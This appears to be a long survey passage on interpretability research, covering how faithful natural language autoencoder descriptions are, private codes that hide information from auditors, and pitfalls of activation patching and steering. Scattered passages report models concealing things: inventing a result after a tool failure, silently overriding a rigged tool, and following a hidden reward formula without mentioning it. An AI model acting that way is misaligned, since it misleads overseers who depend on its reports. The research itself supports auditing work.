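The original tests of natural language autoencoders were weak because a language model could have answered most of them by reading the input. Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that Qwen3 8B could not reliably report from the text, namely the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They asked Qwen for each fact in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few activations than when it read the text. Part of the gain may come from the warm start, which taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test also works only for weaker models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

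They also built an improved verbalizer that reads 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of earlier activations. A short final phase of training rewards claims that a judge can verify. This version did better on most of their tests. To reduce the computation needed to cover a long transcript, they tried describing the average activation over a stretch of text. Averaging made a secret word harder to find, because the word shows up mainly at the start of the reply. But it helped detect that Qwen had invented a result after a tool failed, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage.

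All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 training steps, but the descriptions then became less informative about the period of a book and about how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that details that help rebuild the activation displace details that would help an auditor. A higher fraction of variance explained therefore does not guarantee a more useful description.

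In one of their tests, Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. When Qwen chose the marked option, a judge had to tell from the description whether the square had misled Qwen or Qwen would have made the same mistake anyway. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and none of the new designs raised them substantially. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other circumstances. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

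## Whether the decoded descriptions are true

A natural language autoencoder is trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. That objective does not compare the description with the text the model being explained was reading, or with what that model did next. A description can therefore allow accurate reconstruction and still be false, and researchers have found that the text does not support most of the specific claims in such descriptions.

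### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains what the activation does. Their example is a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words altered the rebuilt vector.

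For example, in the toy network from the first section, the activation for a patient with $t = 3$ and $a = 5$ is $(8, -2)$. Suppose a verbalizer produces a description with three claims: the patient's temperature is 3 above average, their age is 5 above average, and their age is raising the output. A reconstructor can compute $(3 + 5, 3 - 5) = (8, -2)$ from the first two claims and get a perfect score, but the third claim is false because the network's output doesn't depend on age.

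Editing a decoded description can change what the model does, but this does not show that the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Descriptions of the activation at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and the new line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house". Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence that the activation affects the rhyme. But that evidence comes from the model's output, and a misleading word that pointed to the same region of latent space would have reconstructed the activation just as well.

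### How often the claims are false

Claims about the input are easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge the claims in each description. Haiku judged about 64% of claims about themes to be true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the subject of the text. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

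The researchers also described the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. Recurrence is useful evidence, but the descriptions are not independent. Neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer describes them all, so a systematic error in the verbalizer could also recur across tokens.

The reconstructor was a weak check on individual claims. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one, and deleting an on-topic false claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this order if the score rewards closeness, since a false claim on the right topic still points in roughly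 the right direction. They add that if reconstruction penalized false claims enough, training would remove them, but the rate of false claims in the Claude autoencoders stayed roughly flat.

In smaller open models, training seems to make the descriptions less accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split descriptions into claims and compare each claim with the source text. For four decoders that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims. One source text gave a singer's stage name and real name, but the description gave three different invented real names.

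Lek and colleagues then retrained the method on three open models. As reconstruction improved, a second model could infer more about the text from the description alone. But unsupported claims and writing defects also increased, and an index combining the two correlated with the fraction of variance explained at 0.78 to 0.96.

These rates probably overstate how many claims are false. The judge counts a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it, so a correct claim about something the model was planning would presumably be counted as unsupported. Still, a large share of the unsupported material imitates the input. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a finding by Anurin that the released decoders largely summarize their input and rely heavily on invented quotations.

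### Starting from false descriptions

Before the main training, the verbalizer learns to imitate summaries written by Claude. A July 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, which Lek and colleagues cite, tested how much these summaries matter. The researchers trained one decoder on the usual summaries and another on false statements related to the text, which Claude wrote at their request. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The rest of the training was the same. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the decoders' claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

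| Initial descriptions | Variance explained: start / end of main training | Plausible claims: start / end of main training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 / 0.70 | 21% / 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 / 0.68 | 0.08% / 0.7% |

The main training almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but the decoder that started from false descriptions still made almost entirely false claims. The normal decoder became less accurate as its reconstruction improved. Part of the explanation may be that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A decoder trained only on each summary's final paragraph, which describes the last token, reached 0.67.

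Training removed irrelevant content. In one version, Claude ended every summary by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and the sentence disappeared from the decoder's output within 100 steps. In another, Claude expressed a love of Carthage throughout the summary, and after 200 steps only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words that were the same for every activation wasted space. But a false statement that varies with the activation can still be useful, because the reconstructor can learn which activations it accompanies.

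The experiment used one small, dated model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's configuration. Even its normal decoder was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the effect could be weaker in larger models. The experiment does show that a decoder can get a high reconstruction score even when its descriptions are almost completely false.

### Changing one claim at a time

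Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which claims the reconstruction depends on. For a claim $c$ in a description $z$, a language model replaces $c$ with a false alternative and leaves the rest alone, which gives $z_{\neg c}$. The test then measures how far the reconstruction score falls:

$$\Delta(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $r$ is the similarity between the rebuilt activation and the original, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto applied this to 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released decoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The decoder's descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases. It lowered the score by more than 0.02 in 4.2% of cases and by more than 0.10 in 1.6%.

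The 2% is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control with a topic the activation was known to encode, the test detected the topic only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%. The edits also have to be small. The first language model Dingeto tried often rewrote the words around the claim, which inflated the result about sevenfold. The final figures therefore come from a model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

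Paraphrasing a whole description preserved 89% of the score, while masking its content words preserved only 4%. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of the input and that most of the specific facts are missing from the activation. A verbalizer that has to produce a full description therefore cannot get the missing facts from the activation.

Another 2026 experiment seems to contradict this result. It replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in a description at once with others of the same kind. For a decoder trained on Qwen3.6-27B, this lowered the fraction of variance explained by 0.219, compared with 0.072 for rewriting the general framing and keeping the specifics. The asymmetry was larger in Anthropic's released decoders. Both results can be right if several details in a description carry overlapping information, so that the others compensate when only one is changed.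 About 90% of the specifics in the Qwen3.6-27B descriptions had no support in the input, so false details apparently helped the reconstructor.

### Private codes

A false detail can help, and this is easiest to see when the right answer is known. Dingeto trained small language models on stories made from a template, each with a person, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The verbalizer received an activation from the middle of the story, before the activity and ending appeared.

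In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror, and still scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another word lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing the correct name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor had learned to treat the false words as standing for something else, which Dingeto calls a private code. The word for Mia's activity was also part of this code, although the model had not yet processed the text saying what she would do.

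Such codes developed in all five runs of the standard training. To expose them, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that never saw the pair's descriptions. In the parts of the story that carried codes, the original reconstructor depended on 53–89% of the claims, and the second on 8–23%. The second still depended on the true claims, so the drop was not simply due to a worse model.

It is unclear how far large decoders use such codes. The paraphrasing test on the Claude autoencoders rules out a code that depends on exact wording. But the test would miss a code made of false facts, because a paraphrase of "Mia is at the market" still puts her at a market. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a more informative comparison across models, which it attributes to Anurin. One model's reconstructor could still use descriptions written for another model, but its reconstructions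 were worse, by an amount equal to losing roughly 20 to 60% of the improvement from the main training. Much of the content is therefore not private to one model. The loss could come from codes or from ordinary differences between the models.

### Whether the text adds anything to the input

A true description may still be of little use if it only repeats the model's input. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested Patchscopes and readers trained on the LatentQA data for this problem. They call information privileged if someone can get it from the model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

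They began with the six factual tasks from the previous section, such as naming an athlete's sport. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B that received the input text and the question, but no activations, averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA reader. Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only copy scored 68% and the reader 61%. They also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations and had an ordinary Llama answer from the recovered text. This again averaged 64% when the activations for all tokens were available. The reader's success on these tasks is therefore no evidence that it does more than recover the input text, though these results do not prove that it works this way.

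Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of invented people, which the LatentQA reader had not been trained on. Each person had a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. The reader named the right country 72% of the time when the attributes matched what a person's name would suggest, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. After the shuffle, its answers fitted the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so they were mostly based on the names. When both the people and the attributes were made up, the LatentQA reader and Patchscopes scored zero on every question.

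The error also occurred in the opposite direction. A reader that had learned the made-up facts attributed them to a target model that had never seen them. Its answers matched those facts 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Guessing accounts for some of these matches, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a faithful reader should not have reported any of these facts.

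The study used models of about 8 billion parameters and did not test natural language autoencoders. Activation oracles, which train on far more examples, later answered some questions about fictional people correctly, so some of this knowledge can be read from activations. Natural language autoencoders avoid the mismatch because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. However, the verbalizer's own weights may then supply the answer, as in the auditing game.

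A more practical standard is whether a description helps predict how the model would respond to a different prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) apply this standard in *Would this change your answer?*, which Bazzani and Mossing cite. Their system searches for unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the maximum. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

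Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict from a transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Access to activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions, or those of models from OpenAI and Google. The tools sometimes revealed something relevant and sometimes misled the predictor. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly stated that the feature caused it only 0.6% of the time. These results measure the gap that Šekrst and Geld describe, using ordinary conversations.

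### Rewarding more than one point

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way the reconstructor answers, which is with a single vector. Let $h$ be an activation of length 1, $u$ the rebuilt vector, also of length 1, and $\mu(z)$ the average of all the activations that could have produced the description $z$. The smallest possible expected error is

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - u \rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

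Suppose there are four equally likely activations, $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The description "horizontal" rules out half of them. But the remaining two average to zero, as all four do, so the description doesn't reduce the error, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy lies halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and far from the other two. Without a description, the best guess is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a squared error of 0.5. With the description "horizontal", only $(1, 0)$ fits, and the error is close to 0. Flow-NLA adds up these reductions in error over many noise levels.

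| Model | Unsupported claims: standard / Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy from the description: standard / Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% / 71.9% | 79.7% / 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% / 60.8% | 84.2% / 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% / 72.8% | 77.5% / 78.4% |

The descriptions remained about as informative and had fewer writing defects, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevents the increase in unsupported claims that normally comes with training, and the rate stays near or below its level after the warm start. The new reward still does not measure truth, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour unsupported wording. They also caution that other differences between the training runs could explain part of the improvement.

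### Recovering the text first

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, separate reading the activation from answering questions about it. In their method, AVPO, one model turns an activation into its best reconstruction of the source text. A second model, which receives neither the activation nor the source text, answers questions from that reconstruction. When an answer is wrong, a user can read the reconstruction to see which step failed.

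The first model learns to reproduce source texts. It then generates eight attempts for each activation, and further training makes it prefer high-scoring attempts over low-scoring ones. The score combines questions about the gist and details with a comparison of the names and numbers against those in the source. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Qwen model trained this way scored 0.625 on gist and 0.623 on details, compared with 0.454 and 0.531 for the best earlier reader. Fine-tuning on the best attempts alone helped very little.

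In a test on one-sentence summaries of patient notes, AVPO invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, while readers trained to answer questions did so in 87 to 99%. But it gave the correct name in only 3%, so it improved by leaving names out. It also identified the patient's sex no more often than a model given no text (70%), while the other readers were almost always right. AVPO also made the small Qwen model's outputs more repetitive. The share in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 37%.

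Li and colleagues conclude that much of a reader's description repeats the input, and they treat this as a criticism. AVPO accepts the same conclusion, which makes it a good way to find out how much of a text survives in an activation. It is less suited to finding a thought that was never in the text, because its training rewards only agreement with the source.

### Rewarding true claims

A more direct fix is to check the claims and reward the true ones. Bazzani and Mossing added such a reward for the last 50 steps of training, with a language model as the judge. Claims that the judge could check against the context became substantially more accurate. Most of their other tests showed no meaningful decline, but the descriptions became less sensitive to steering. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, presumably because vague claims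 are rarely false.

The experiment that replaced names and numbers used a simpler reward, the share of names and numbers in a description that also occur in the input. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while the fraction of variance explained went from 0.413 to 0.419. The false details were therefore not necessary for reconstruction. However, the reward only measures string matches, so a description could score well while saying something false about a person named in the input.

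Dingeto trained a verbalizer with a reward meant to make reconstruction depend on more of its claims. The reward went up because the verbalizer learned to merge and repackage its sentences, but an independent check showed no improvement. Choosing the most truthful of five descriptions lowered the rate of false claims only from 75% to 69%. Dingeto prefers to train the target model itself so that chosen information stays readable.

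### Using descriptions as hypotheses

Descriptions can still supply hypotheses to test by other means. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly internal features affect an output, and found features for a number ending in 91 that were active before the tool ran.

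The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph supports the account of where the answer came from, but it does not test this interpretation of the references to deception.

Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are missing where auditors need them most. The objection is strong for evaluation awareness, where the controls show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. That state might be a belief about being tested or just a response to prompts that look artificial. The objection is weaker for hidden objectives, because researchers can test a claim about a model's objective against its behavior on new prompts and possibly against its training data, which is how the developers confirmed the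 cause of the Russian replies. Descriptions can also narrow the search when nobody knows what to look for, which may be why they helped in the auditing game but not in predicting the effects of a given edit.

Šekrst and Geld propose that reports list claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does, and mark the latter as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. They also propose publishing the error rate for claims that can be checked, as a minimum for the error rate of claims that cannot. Fact-checking rewards would undermine the second proposal, because they lower the error rate for claims about the input but may leave claims about the model's reasoning as unreliable as before. An auditor would then need an error rate from claims the reward did not cover, such as predictions about how the model responds to an edited prompt.

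## Perturbing activations inside the model

To test whether a network uses the information that a probe or decoder finds, researchers must intervene by changing the activation and running the rest of the network on the result.

This differs from a latent traversal, which sends the changed activation to a separate decoder. In the toy network, the patient with $t = 3$ and $a = 5$ has the activation $(8, -2)$ and the output 6. Adding $(2, -2)$ gives $(10, -4)$. A decoder turns this into an older patient, with $t = 3$ and $a = 7$, but the network still outputs 6.

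### Four kinds of intervention

Ablation sets part of an activation to a fixed value, usually zero or the average. Activation patching inserts the value that the same part takes on another input. To remove a probed property, researchers subtract the activation's component along the probe's direction. Steering adds a multiple of some direction. Here is what each does to the same patient:

| Intervention | New activation | Output |
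|---|---|---|
| None | $(8, -2)$ | 6 |
| Ablation: set $h_1$ to its average, 0 | $(0, -2)$ | −2 |
| Patching from a patient with $t = 0$, $a = 5$ | $(5, -5)$ | 0 |
| Removal of the age direction, $(1, -1)$ | $(3, 3)$ | 6 |
| Steering by $(2, 2)$ | $(10, 0)$ | 10 |

The ablation shows that the output depends on something in $h_1$, but doesn't identify what. It also does more than delete information, because the resulting activation, $(0, -2)$, is that of a different patient, with $t = -1$ and $a = 1$.

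Patching is more specific if the two inputs differ in only one property. The patients in the table differ only in temperature, so the change in output must come from that difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example for language models. A researcher stores a component's activation while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

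The removal in the table makes the age probe return 0 for every patient but does not change the outputs, so this network does not use age. In a larger network, an unchanged output is weaker evidence that the network does not use a property, because other directions may also carry it. A changed output can also be misleading, because a direction learned from patients who were older and also had higher temperatures mixes age with temperature.

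Steering shows only that moving an activation along a direction changes the output. It needs no second input, so the user can push the activation further than any real input would.

### Patching along a single direction

A concept may correspond to a direction instead of a whole component, so researchers often patch only the part of an activation that lies along a unit vector $v$. If the base input has the activation $h_b$ and the source input has $h_s$, the patched activation is

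$$h_b + \big(v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns $v$ by gradient descent, so that the patched model answers as it would for the source input.

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction the network does not use. Suppose the activation is $(h_1, h_2)$ and the output is $h_2$. The source input gives $(1, 0)$ and the base input gives $(-1, 0)$, so the output is 0 for both. Their difference is $(2, 0)$, and its component along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ is $\sqrt2$. The patch therefore adds $\sqrt2\, v = (1, 1)$:

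$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1, although $h_2$ was 0 for both inputs. The inputs differ in $h_1$, which is disconnected from the output. The output depends on $h_2$, which is dormant because neither input changes it. Patching along either coordinate alone therefore has no effect. Patching along the diagonal changes the output because the difference in $h_1$ determines the size of the patch, and part of that patch is added to $h_2$. Patching the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves the output at 0, because the rest of the patch adds $(1, -1)$ and cancels the change in $h_2$.

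Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. After a clause saying that Mary and John went to the store, the model should complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this ability to certain attention heads and found no significant role for the block of neurons (the MLP) in layer 8, which lies between those heads. The researchers swapped activations between sentences that listed the names in opposite orders, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name was lost. A loss of 100% means the preference is gone on average, and a loss above 100% means it has reversed.

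| Site | Learned direction | Without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, the learned direction kept most of its effect without the part that the relevant attention heads cannot read. In the MLP, most of the effect came from a part that the layer's output weights provably discard. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

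### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see the finding as a result of how networks distribute information over many units. Natural activations vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part.

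Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. It maps a number $x$ to the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third coordinate carries the signal, so $(0, 0, 1)$ is a faithful direction. Subtracting its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a patch along this remainder has only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject a faithful direction.

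The same calculation for the illusory direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, leaves 40%, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remainder to length 1. Both directions then keep their full effect, because this network's output depends on the activations only along a single line. Neither version of the test correctly distinguishes the two directions here, but the test does work in the two-coordinate example, where the remainder is the dormant $h_2$.

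Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. A 50% fall in preference can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a task, so a component matters if patching it consistently removes half the preference, even if the answer rarely changes. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions to replace one fact with another, such as a landmark's city. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and would probably not work for others.

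Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't strictly rule out another reading of the GPT-2 result, in which the MLP contains two meaningful signals that cancel. They find this unlikely because, by their argument, such a pair would exist in every MLP between two components that communicate, whatever its weights. Much of the disagreement is about what the patch is evidence for. It correctly shows what the network would do with the activation $(0, 1)$, but not how the network handles its real inputs, because neither input produces that activation.

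### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use the effect of patching the whole activation as a reference for any learned direction. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output. For small changes, a patch along a unit vector $d$ changes the output by

$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of the whole patch. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole patch only if the others have a combined effect of the opposite sign. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the whole patch has an effect of 1, the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. Training that rewards a larger effect will find the halfway direction,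 even though the input changes the activation only along $(1, 0)$.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen language models. At the last activation before the output, patching the whole activation exactly reproduces the source input's output. Patching only a direction that DAS had trained to make the source's answer more likely moved the output further, and the median ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the full effect across models. When the researchers changed only the training objective, to match the full effect, the result was typically within 3% of it. Inside six smaller models, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites.

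They recommend reporting the effect of patching a learned direction as a multiple of the effect of patching the whole activation at the same site. If patching the whole activation has no effect, an effect from the learned direction is not evidence that the network uses the site. For example, one of their models was given "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and had to summarize the film. At "cherished" in layer 10, patching the learned direction produced 0.86 of the full effect, compared with 0.10 for the whole activation. Holding the later attention weights at their original values removed 89% of the learned direction's effect, so the patch worked mostly by changing where the model attended.

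This comparison would have caught the MLP direction in GPT-2, but it measures only the size of an effect. In the toy network with three coordinates, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole patch, so it would pass.

### Activations outside the normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls an activation divergent if it lies outside the range that natural inputs of the intended class produce. Divergence is harmless if it does not affect what later layers compute. It can undermine an explanation if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention.

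Nobody knows which successful interventions in an ordinary network relied on a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit has a threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt reaches, so the model's normal behaviour does not change. To test whether an intervention relied on the planted pathways, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and checked whether the intervention's effect disappeared.

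Measuring how far the changed activation lies from normal ones did not reveal the false successes. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", a random false success was farther from its nearest normal activation than a random genuine success only 21 to 46% of the time, so false successes were, if anything, closer to normal activations.

Liu and Chen's own test restricts each neuron in later layers to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range, the test ranked false successes correctly 82–100% of the time. That is close to a best case, since the test is designed to detect this kind of anomaly. When every neuron stayed in its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to 39–70% on the three larger models. A refined version helped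 in most cases but remained at chance for one model.

Learned directions were especially prone to the problem. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with pathways visible in individual neurons, and 81 to 100% of its successes came mostly from those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring for those models, but the check could have missed unusual combinations of neuron activity. When the researchers barred DAS from the main directions of variation in an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task relied on out-of-range activity.

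### Backup pathways and the choice of layer

An intervention can also show no effect at a site that the network uses. If an alarm sounds when either of two smoke detectors reads 1, and both do, ablating one detector won't stop the alarm. Language models can behave similarly even if the second component is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others in which later components took over after researchers ablated an earlier one. In such cases, ablating one component at a time makes each look unimportant. Tanyel and Ayvaz reduce this risk by also measuring how much a site adds when they patch it together with another part of the sentence.

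The right layer to patch depends on where the information is at that stage of the computation. In the film review, patching either "sweet" or "cherished" at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. By layer 10, patching "cherished" had little effect because the model had moved the sentiment to the last word. Someone who tested only "cherished" at layer 10 could wrongly conclude that the word did not affect the answer. Patching every position in a layer avoids this error but doesn't show where the information is, since it reproduces the source's output at any layer.

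A patch can also fail because its site is too small. Wu and colleagues used DAS to find where GPT-2 represents the order of the two names. Patches changed the answer as intended 11% of the time at the input to layer 8 and 69% of the time at its output, but patching any single attention head in that layer never worked, because the information was spread over many heads.

### Predicting and controlling

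The best direction for predicting a property from an activation is often a poor direction for changing the model's behaviour. In the example with two coordinates, $h_1$ identifies the input perfectly and has no effect on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a similar case in a real model, from a 2026 study in which Konrad and colleagues could decode the moral framing of a text but found no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

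*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared methods by how well they steer language models. The researchers tried to make four models mention ten topics, such as yoga or coffee, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. The methods included probes, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the model's own output weights to an earlier activation to see which words score highest, and the tuned lens adds a learned correction. To steer with a lens, the researchers raised the score of the chosen word and converted the scores back into an activation.

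Every probe identified its topic with 100% accuracy on new sentences, but getting the model to produce the topic took much larger changes to the activations with probes than with the lenses. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned accidental features of their training sentences. For the sparse autoencoders, they blame inaccurate labels, such as a "coffee" feature that sometimes stood for beans. The lenses succeeded about 50 to 60% of the time while keeping the text nearly as coherent as normal. Stronger steering made the models repeat themselves. Asking for the topic in the prompt balanced success and coherence better than any intervention.

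The test favours the lenses because it checks whether a particular word appears, and a lens raises the score of that word. The researchers could not make a model answer in French with the logit lens. The result for sparse autoencoders also depended on which features they chose. Jørgensen and Hansen later matched features to topics more carefully and steered almost as reliably as prompting did.

The directions from sparse autoencoders were also nearly perpendicular to those from the lenses, even when steering with either made the model produce the topic. Successful steering therefore does not show that a direction is the model's only representation of a concept. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that autoencoders and probes mainly capture the text the model has already processed, while the lenses capture what it is about to output.

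### Steering with edited descriptions

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", they were steering with an edited description from a natural language autoencoder. They scaled the difference $\Delta$ between the two rebuilt activations to a chosen multiple $\alpha$ of the length of the model's activation $h$ before adding it:

$$h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

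The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may preserve only part of it. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have made that word more likely without changing a plan.

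A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the token ending the formula, and added the resulting vector at that token. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

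The edit contained no instruction to produce odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the vector changed how the model interpreted the formula. But a random vector is a weak control, because most random directions have little effect. A vector associated with penalties might make the model follow the user's instructions more closely in general, which would also produce more odd numbers. Applying the same edit to a formula that rewards odd numbers would help distinguish the two explanations. The model should give more even numbers if the vector reverses the meaning of the reward, but keep giving odd ones if the vector only makes it follow instructions more closely.

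## Training the model so that it can be explained

The methods in the previous sections explain a network that has already been trained. Some researchers think it is better to change the model, either by making it simple enough to understand or by training it so that chosen parts have a known meaning.

### Interpretable models for high-stakes decisions

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read directly. An explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a defendant cannot tell whether their own case is among the other 10%.

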